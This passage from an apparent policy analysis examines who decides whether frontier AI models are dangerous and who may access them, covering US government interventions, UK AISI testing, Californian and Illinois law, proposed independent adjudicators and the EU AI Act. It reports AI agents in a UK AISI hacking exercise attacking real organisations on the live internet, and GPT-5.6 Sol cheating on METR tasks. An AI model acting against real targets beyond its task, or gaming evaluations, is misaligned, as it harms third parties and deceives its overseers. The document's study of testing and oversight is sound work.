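OpenAI's own risk threshold did not require this restriction. The company said that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of that threshold and was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted some delay on safety grounds while objecting to the government's control over the list. It also had a commercial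 reason to object, since it wanted to sell the model.

OpenAI's list of 20 approved customers was harder to examine than Glasswing's. Anthropic had named many of its first partners and explained how it chose them, but outsiders could not tell whether any of OpenAI's customers intended to test the model independently.

### UK AISI's August report

The UK AI Security Institute tested both companies' models in July. In one exercise, it asked AI agents to solve a hacking challenge, with 122 runs across several models. It reported in August that in 10 of those runs an agent had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions it counted, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers switched off, took the other two.

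The attempts failed, and UK AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper that Willison quoted on 5 August. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that the institute also said its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

The figures made Mythos 5 look much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a fair comparison would need the number of runs for each model. If most of the 122 runs used Mythos 5, it would naturally have produced most of the incidents. Anthropic later provided a better comparison by restarting several models from the same point in the record of one run. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% applies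 only to that situation, but it supports the impression that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour.

### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out of testing before a release. Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to give access to others, including international partners, "as quickly as possible".

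British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to the Financial Times, cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office said publicly the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. De Zoete stressed that his institute could still test a range of models that marked jumps in ability across the industry.

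On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*.

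### Retaliation or export policy?

Four weeks after UK AISI published a report that embarrassed Anthropic, the company released a model without giving it to the institute. That same week, OpenAI, whose model had accounted for only two of the 19 actions, gave the institute Astra. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic withheld its model because of the report. It may instead have been following the wishes of the US government, which wanted to see new models before any foreign body did. Anthropic did not answer press questions about its reasons.

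| Fact | If Anthropic was retaliating | If it was following US policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exclusion came four weeks after the critical report | Expected | A coincidence |
| OpenAI gave Astra to UK AISI in the same week | Expected | Needs an explanation |
| No organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 | Hard to explain | Expected |
| The White House also asked OpenAI to withhold new models | Hard to explain | Expected |
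| UK AISI regained access after the White House changed its position | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Anthropic and UK AISI published reviews of the July incident in October | Somewhat surprising | Unsurprising |

The policy explanation fits the facts better. A company that wanted to punish one tester would not need to exclude every foreign organisation, including paying customers. Anthropic had also just disclosed that its own agents had breached outside organisations, so UK AISI's report added to an embarrassment that was already public.

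The Astra test is the main problem for this explanation, but Anthropic's June settlement may account for it. Lutnick had made Anthropic agree to cooperate on protocols for future models, and he could reimpose the controls. OpenAI had no publicly known agreement of this kind. American officials might also have finished testing Astra before UK AISI received it, which would fit a policy of testing models first.

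But the official's claim that the policy applied to every new frontier model is doubtful. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, so unless American testers had gone first then too, the policy was newer than the official suggested. Its date is also uncertain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a White House order in September had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but the company had announced the restriction when it released the model on 1 September. Officials may have made an earlier, unreported request, or Anthropic may have anticipated what they wanted.

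A mixed motive is still possible. An executive annoyed by the August report could have been glad to comply with a government that wanted UK AISI to wait. There is no direct evidence of this, but Anthropic could have weakened the suspicion by explaining the exclusion when the press asked.

### Access in October and November

The White House withdrew its request in October. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without conflict with the administration, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. On 12 October, Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear from his statement whether the institute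 had received Mythos 5.1.

Britain continued to work with Anthropic. Later that month, UK AISI and Anthropic published their findings on the July incident, and the British government announced a biosecurity laboratory with support from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the same package gave UK AISI more funding.

The clearest evidence of restored access is that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, according to an OpenAI statement reported by TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute used a version without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The model took just over five hours to break through Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months building, according to The Straits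 Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. UK AISI published the result on 1 December and said it planned to test other companies' models.

The institute still had no guarantee of access, because its agreements with developers were voluntary and the White House had shown it could override them with a request. Narayan said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

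### What changes when a government decides

Government control means that the developer is no longer the only judge of its own model. Anthropic could not dismiss Amazon's report on its own authority, and it had to offer American testers earlier access than it might otherwise have. A government can also hold competing companies to the same rule, so a cautious developer does not lose customers to a careless one. The US government did this only partly, because it recalled Anthropic's models but merely delayed OpenAI's.

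The government also explained itself less than the developers had. OpenAI published test results when it declared Astra Critical, and Anthropic eventually released error rates for Mythos Preview. The public learned about Lutnick's terms from a letter that a news agency had seen, and about the September request from unnamed sources. Officials had good reason to conceal a working bypass, but they could have done so and still disclosed the standard they had applied and who had made the decision.

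People who lost access had nowhere obvious to appeal. Anthropic negotiated with the government and got its models back, and UK AISI had a minister to lobby for it. A foreign university group that lost access to Fable 5 in June had neither option, and the government had given no procedure for such a group to show that its work was safe.

The government also had interests of its own. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI in war. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. This does not show that the June order was a punishment, since OpenAI also faced restrictions two weeks later, but the officials should have had to justify the order to someone outside the dispute. The government also had an interest in learning about new hacking abilities before other countries did.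 That can be a sound security aim, because it lets officials repair their own systems first, but it also gives them a reason to keep foreign testers waiting longer than safety requires.

Nationality was a new ground for exclusion and a poor guide to risk. UK AISI had years of experience with dangerous models that an American customer might have lacked. A government can also exclude a tester from several companies' models at once. UK AISI could still test Astra when only Anthropic withheld its new model, but the September request covered new models from both companies.

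## Illinois, California and proposals for an outside body to decide

When the US government decided who could use new models in 2026, it published no criteria and offered no appeal. Legislators and researchers have looked for more orderly ways to take part of the decision away from developers, which differ in how much power the company keeps. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework. A reviewer can also assess whether the developer's reasoning was sound. Under external adjudication, a body other than the developer makes the threshold determination or can overturn it. Illinois has legislated for audits and Anthropic has accepted some review, but external adjudication by an independent body is still a proposal in the United States.

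### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a frontier safety framework describing how it defines and assesses its thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

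The developer still chooses the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It must follow the framework it publishes, but it can rewrite that framework and has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. In principle, a company could raise a threshold just before a model would cross it and explain the change after releasing the model.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers exaggeration as well as concealment, so a developer that knowingly invented a danger to get rid of a critic would apparently break the law. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The exemption is sensible because an honest "cannot rule out" determination could otherwise bring a fine, but it also makes a dishonest one hard to punish. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation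 is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with these duties.

An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required a yearly outside audit starting in 2030. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the law.

### The Illinois audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats much of the wording of California's SB 53, including the passage that lets developers set their own thresholds.

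| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer |
| Who makes the determination | The developer | The developer |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General |
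| Protection for researchers' access | None | None |

The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Charnock and colleagues recommended much the same precautions for outside evaluators.

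Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes these audits as compliance audits. Whether an auditor can dispute a threshold determination therefore depends on how the developer wrote its framework. Suppose a framework sets the cyber threshold at passing a named test in half of a model's attempts. If a model does so and the developer declares that it fell short, the developer has broken its own rule, and the auditor has to report the deviation. If the framework instead leaves the decision to the chief executive's overall judgement, the auditor can confirm only that the chief executive made a judgement. Audits should be more useful in disputes over what a framework requires, such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

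The Act may also let the auditor challenge a company's danger determination under its ban on false or misleading statements. The ban is in the same section as the framework rules, and the audit covers compliance with that whole section. An auditor who found that a company had announced a danger its own tests contradicted could apparently report it. The good-faith exemption applies here too, so the auditor could object to a dishonest or unreasonable determination but not to an honest mistake.

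A critical audit report would not change the determination. The auditor can describe deviations and recommend better procedures, and the Attorney General can then seek a penalty. The company publishes the report with its own redactions and also sends the state a redacted copy, so officials deciding whether to act would start with an incomplete document. The company must describe and justify its redactions and keep the full version.

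A yearly audit could also easily come too late. OpenAI declared one model High in February 2026 and another Critical in September, so the company might replace a model before the auditor had decided on it.

Neither state's law gives researchers a right to use a model or protects access they already have. Both laws require developers to describe their approach to outside testing, but a company could probably meet that requirement by reporting that it did very little outside testing. The laws protect employees who warn officials of a catastrophic danger, but not outside evaluators who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. They do make early testing slightly easier, because giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so the developer does not have to publish a report on the model first.

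### Auditing a vague promise

A compliance audit achieves little if the framework requires little of the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Most frameworks also left it unclear who had the final say.

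Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are unsurprising in a young industry. But a company that combined the best practices its competitors had already adopted would have scored 54%, so much of the vagueness was avoidable.

The Illinois and California laws may encourage developers to promise less in their frameworks, because both penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. Public comparisons between companies discourage this, and Illinois auditors could add to that pressure if they reported that a framework was too loose to audit. The Illinois Act requires them to assess the company's internal controls in detail, which gives them some scope to report this.

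### Reviewers who can question the reasoning

Anthropic's February policy largely let the company decide when its risk reports needed outside review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review. This is an improvement, because a company that alone decides when to seek review can avoid it when its case is weak.

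METR's May review faulted the support Anthropic gave for its "very low" rating of the risk from automated research. A compliance auditor might have confirmed only that Anthropic had written the report its policy called for.

A rating that METR found poorly supported may still be correct, and METR could publish its disagreement but not replace the rating with its own. The review gave other critics something specific to cite, which matters most when they cannot access the model themselves.

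California has tried to create more organisations able to do such work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations with conflicts of interest, poor security or a record of misleading reports. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

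A verification organisation could examine a developer's reasoning, which an Illinois auditor is not required to do. But the office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework, and the law explicitly does not require any developer to hire such an organisation. Each organisation must report to the state every year on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but it need not include what it found at any particular company.

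Developers have one modest incentive to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company with weak safeguards might prefer to have no such evidence.

A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 813 that included a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final text has neither, and defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A 2025 draft of AB 1405, also analysed by the California Assembly, applied only to audits required by state statute. SB 53 requires no audits, so the draft's registry rules would not have covered a voluntary audit of a frontier developer.

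### One model, two determinations

Auditors and reviewers who work from each company's own framework can approve opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, pointed out that a model could exceed one company's threshold while a similar model fell below another's. Under Meta's framework at the time, stronger safeguards applied only when a model had every ability needed for a given attack, while other companies might act when a model had only some of them.

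The thresholds for automated AI research illustrate the problem. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI has plausibly caused the pace of progress to roughly double. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months. A model that tripled the pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but not that OpenAI test. The two levels are not exact counterparts, because OpenAI also has a lower level, called High, and its Critical level can halt development. Still, an outside researcher could lose access to a model at one company and keep access to its equivalent at another, even if both companies followed their own rules.

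Ayobami proposes that regulators define common risk levels through lists of observable tasks. A model that performed any task on a list, or one of equal difficulty, would belong to that level. He compares this with bank regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed their own scenarios for testing their resilience. Afterwards the Federal Reserve supplied common scenarios, and the banks ran them through their own financial models. An AI regulator could likewise set the test and the passing mark and let the developer run the test. The developer would no longer choose the standard, but it would still control the evidence.

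In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) also wanted outsiders to help set thresholds as well as test models against them. They noted that food and drug companies are not the sole judges of their products' safety. The comparison supports independent decisions in general, but drug regulators have decades of experience with clinical trials, and there is not yet an equally established way to test frontier models.

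### A red line at two months

A 2026 proposal shows how difficult it would be to apply even a precise threshold. Under it, a developer would halt when an independent body judged that a model's 50% time horizon had passed two months. This horizon, a measure from METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of many lengths.

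The proposal criticised OpenAI's Critical level for AI research as vague and late. Research could run at five times the normal pace for six months, producing two and a half years' worth of progress, before the threshold took effect. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference will accept. The proposal concedes that the two-month figure is somewhat arbitrary, but any fixed number would at least stop a developer from deciding afterwards what it had meant by the threshold.

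METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are a useful test of the proposal. The model cheated on some tasks by getting them marked as solved without doing the work as intended. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, and the proposal assumed that horizons double about every three and a half months.

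| Estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | Share of the 340-hour limit | Time left at that rate of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11.3 hours | 3% | About 17 months |
| 71 hours | 21% | About 8 months |
| Over 270 hours | Over 79% | About 5 weeks at most, and possibly none |

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 properly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the assessor leaves out the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule can change the estimated horizon by a large factor.

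No way of scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure makes a model that often cheats look less capable, so a developer could postpone the halt by not correcting the cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it may be unable to do. Excluding the tasks on which the model cheated assumes it would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard.

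The independent body would also need a standard of proof. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, it might well order a halt for GPT-5.6 Sol, because an estimate of "over 270 hours" does not exclude 340. If it had to find that the model had more likely than not crossed the threshold, it would probably let development continue, so two honest bodies could reach opposite decisions from the same three numbers. Before it sees any results, the body should choose its standard, its scoring rule and what the developer may do while it looks for better evidence. Otherwise it would have the same freedom to interpret the rules that critics object to developers having.

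Better tests would narrow the range, but tests with tasks this long are expensive to build. To measure a two-month horizon directly, METR would need many tasks that each take skilled people about two months, and a way to confirm those times.

### Access tiers and who assigns them

In these proposals and laws, a threshold mainly determines what the developer must do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes using similar thresholds to determine who may use a model. Anyone could download the lowest tier of systems, which would be deliberately limited and intended for learning. The middle tier would be for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as models become more capable. Frontier systems would be open only to vetted organisations with approved purposes.

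An assessor would rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The system would go into the highest tier indicated by any of these. If its developer had not yet shown that it was safe, it could go one tier higher until the developer supplied the evidence.

This rule favours restriction. Suppose an assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly placing a middle-tier system in the frontier tier on each of the four ratings, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Real errors would tend to occur together, which would lower that figure, but it would stay above 10% unless the errors always coincided. In a scheme that controls access, these errors would exclude people with legitimate reasons to use the system.

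Toh and Jain consider three options for who assigns the tier. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Legislators have more authority but act slowly and set crude limits. Toh and Jain recommend an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, with an international organisation to publish common criteria. The body would rely on the developer's safety evidence and declaration of purpose, and would audit both.

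The paper also calls for mandatory structured access in both upper tiers for auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), which is more than either state law provides. But it does not specify who qualifies as a red-teamer, how deeply they may examine the model, or who hears appeals from applicants the evaluation body rejects. If the evaluation body decided all of this itself, its critics could have as much trouble getting access as a developer's critics have now.

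### Expertise, speed and independence

Developers usually know more about their models than any outsider, and Ayobami expects regulators to keep relying on that expertise. The expertise is a good reason for developers to run many of the tests, but a weaker reason for them to judge the results. METR, for example, found a gap in Anthropic's argument without having built the model. An adjudicator would need enough specialists to recognise when a test had failed to draw out a model's abilities, and for some years it would compete with developers to hire them.

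How quickly an adjudicator must rule depends on whether the developer decides that its model has reached a danger threshold. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra the day after it reached that conclusion, and no outside body should have delayed the extra security. A developer could tighten its controls at once and have the adjudicator confirm or reverse the determination by a fixed date. Timing is harder when a developer decides that its model falls short of a threshold. The adjudicator would then have to rule before release, which would take time and reduce sales, or let the public use a possibly dangerous model while it deliberated. A short deadline before release seems worth the lost time and sales for the few models near a threshold, but rivals outside the adjudicator's jurisdiction would gain from every week of delay.

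Payment threatens an adjudicator's independence even when everyone is honest. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year. California lets verification organisations charge the companies they assess, on similar terms. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need a frontier audit, so losing one client could ruin a small audit firm. For a related reason, Newman and colleagues doubted the independence of industry initiatives funded almost entirely by frontier developers.

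Illinois already has part of a remedy: it charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. The state could use a similar levy to pay auditors and assign them itself. This would expose the auditors to political pressure instead, which is a serious concern after the federal government's dealings with Anthropic. California requires working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, which has a similar drawback. The engineers know the subject well, but they may prefer standards that suit their employers.

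An adjudicator would also need access to the model, ideally with its safeguards off. METR once had to accept OpenAI's assurance about internal results, and on another occasion wanted more time and information from Anthropic. If access is voluntary, a developer can refuse it after an unwelcome ruling. The Illinois auditor has a legal right to necessary materials, but the Act does not mention running the model. An adjudicator that cannot run the model could catch a conclusion that contradicted the developer's evidence, but might not notice that the evidence was poor. The EU has given its regulator power to examine models directly.

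Even an adjudicator with full access would decide only whether a model had crossed a threshold. If it confirmed that the model was dangerous, the developer could still choose which researchers to exclude, and those researchers would have no right to object under the two-month proposal or either state's law.

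## The EU AI Act: a regulator that can examine the model itself

The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator demand access to the model itself, which the Illinois audit law does not. The Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can check and overrule a developer's claim that a model is safe. If a developer calls a model dangerous and cuts off researchers' access, the Commission can examine the model but has no clear power to restore that access.

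### From an alert to a fine

The European Commission's online edition of the law sets out the main powers in Articles 90 to 93 and 101.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk to the EU. A simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so an alert needs at least 31 votes. The AI Office does not have to act on an alert, and it can act without one.

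**Information (Article 91).** The Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents it must keep under the Act, and anything else needed to judge whether it is complying. For a danger finding, that could include the test results and the internal report executives used to make their decision. The panel can ask the Commission to send such a request. In each request, the Commission must state the purpose, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect or misleading answer.

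Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a developer's model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can do the work itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lists what the evaluators may see: the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the systems that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer's staff cannot watch what the evaluators try. As written, these rules provide access at least as deep as AL3, the white-box level of outside access.

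Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer for safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, far more than California or Illinois could impose for a violation. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing access to the model. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

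These powers are much stronger against a developer that understates a danger than against one that exaggerates it. If a developer decides that its model falls short of a threshold and the Commission's tests suggest otherwise, the Commission can insist on safeguards or stop sales in the EU. But if the developer declares that its model has crossed the threshold and the tests suggest that the model is weaker than claimed, nothing in Article 93 lets the Commission cancel the declaration or order wider access. The Commission could fine a developer that had misled it in reply to an information request, but an honest developer that was merely too cautious would have done nothing wrong. Few people would want a regulator to force the release of a model that its maker considers dangerous. Restoring a few vetted researchers' access would be a much smaller step, but the Act does not provide for that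 either.

### What the Code of Practice leaves to developers

A voluntary code gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its rules on safety and security. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The others must meet the Act's requirements another way.

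The developer still decides whether its model is dangerous. For each systemic risk, it defines tiers of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards for each tier. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case, for example, tests failed to draw out the model's full ability. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The Code gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard, so a trusted-access programme is a normal response to finding that a model is dangerous.

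The tiers do have to be measurable. It is doubtful whether OpenAI's "many hardened real-world critical systems" would qualify.

The AI Office also gets far better evidence than the public does. Signatories must send it their unredacted frameworks. They must also send a report on each model by the time they release the model, although the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days. The report must justify the decision that the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

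### The exceptions to outside testing

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions:

- The developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe. This means that it is as safe as, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's criteria.
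- The developer could not secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

A developer that relies on either exception must justify this in its report to the AI Office.

A danger finding makes the exception for comparably safe models harder to use. A developer that has announced a new level of hacking ability can hardly claim the model is no riskier than the last one. But the comparison is separate for each kind of risk, so the same model might still be exempt from outside testing for biological risk. A successor might also be exempt if the dangerous model had passed its assessment and the developer could use it as the new reference.

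The exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator is easier to abuse. Evaluators need technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. A model that can break into hardened systems justifies stricter rules than usual, and some university groups could not meet them. A developer that wanted no outside testing could set terms that no qualified group would accept, then report that it had found nobody. The AI Office should be sceptical of that claim from a company that has worked with METR, Irregular or UK AISI for years. A US government request to keep a model from foreign testers would not justify the exception either, because American evaluators would still be available.

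A developer that never releases the model may not need an exception. The Code requires the full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. During development, a signatory can run lighter tests that do not have to meet the Code's standards for evaluations, including the one on outside evaluators. A developer that declares a model too dangerous to sell may therefore be able to deny all outsiders access to it. But according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has generally placed the model on the market, and the exemption for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. Using a withheld model inside a European office could therefore trigger the duties.

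Evaluators who are let in must have "adequate" access to the model. The Future of Life Institute's examples of such access include the model's written reasoning, the probabilities behind its outputs, its internal calculations, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Access to these would come close to AL3, but a developer could argue that less was adequate for a particular test.

### Researchers who apply for access

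The Code's second rule on outside testing applies once a model is on sale. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This rule also exempts comparably safe models, but it has no exception for developers that cannot find evaluators.

Academics can apply for these places, and the developer must publish the criteria for judging applications. The developer promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for their tests or for publishing their findings. It may delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. Evaluators are protected from retaliation as long as they follow the developer's disclosure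 procedure and do not, for example, misuse confidential user data or knowingly endanger the public. These terms are much better for researchers than those in OpenAI's 2025 sample contracts.

This comes closer to guaranteeing a minimum level of access than any of the other laws and frameworks so far. A danger finding strengthens it, because a developer that calls its model dangerous would have trouble claiming the exception for safe models. But the Code sets no minimum number of evaluators. The developer also writes the selection criteria and can make them stricter for the version without safeguards, which researchers most need to check a danger finding.

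The promise not to retaliate covers only evaluators the developer has accepted, so a researcher who tests the public product without applying cannot rely on it. The Code gives rejected applicants no way to appeal. For researchers who are not accepted, it only suggests bug bounties and scientific collaboration with academia, among other methods a developer could use to monitor a model after release.

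### If a developer ended academic access

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code sells a model in Europe and gives ten university groups access to a version without safeguards. One group publishes a result that embarrasses the developer. A month later, the developer declares that the model has crossed its cyber threshold, ends all ten groups' access, and keeps two evaluators under contract.

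The academics would struggle to make a formal complaint. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of general-purpose model developers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers those articles, but only companies that have built an AI system on the model can use it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a developer, such as engineers and contractors. The two remaining evaluators might qualify for it, but academics without a contract probably would not. The academics could still write to the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel, though they would have no right to a decision.

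If the Commission investigated, it could request evidence that no outsider could obtain, including the test results behind the finding, the criteria for choosing evaluators, and internal messages about ending access. Those messages might show that staff had planned the cyber tests long before the embarrassing paper, or that executives had discussed the paper first. Such evidence would help show whether the developer had acted out of caution or strategy. The Commission could then test the model to see whether it had crossed the threshold.

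The only time period the rules set is a minimum of 21 days for the developer to reply, so the durations below are invented.

| Step | Time limit in the rules | Assumed duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information, answer and review | Deadline for the answer set in each request | 8 weeks |
| Access to the model | Set in each decision | 3 weeks |
| Evaluation | None | 8 weeks |
| Developer's reply to preliminary findings | At least 21 days | 3 weeks |
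| Final decision | None | 4 weeks |

The total is 26 weeks, not counting any court case. As with the Illinois audits, the developer might have replaced the model by then. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases if it sees an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market, which would not help the academics.

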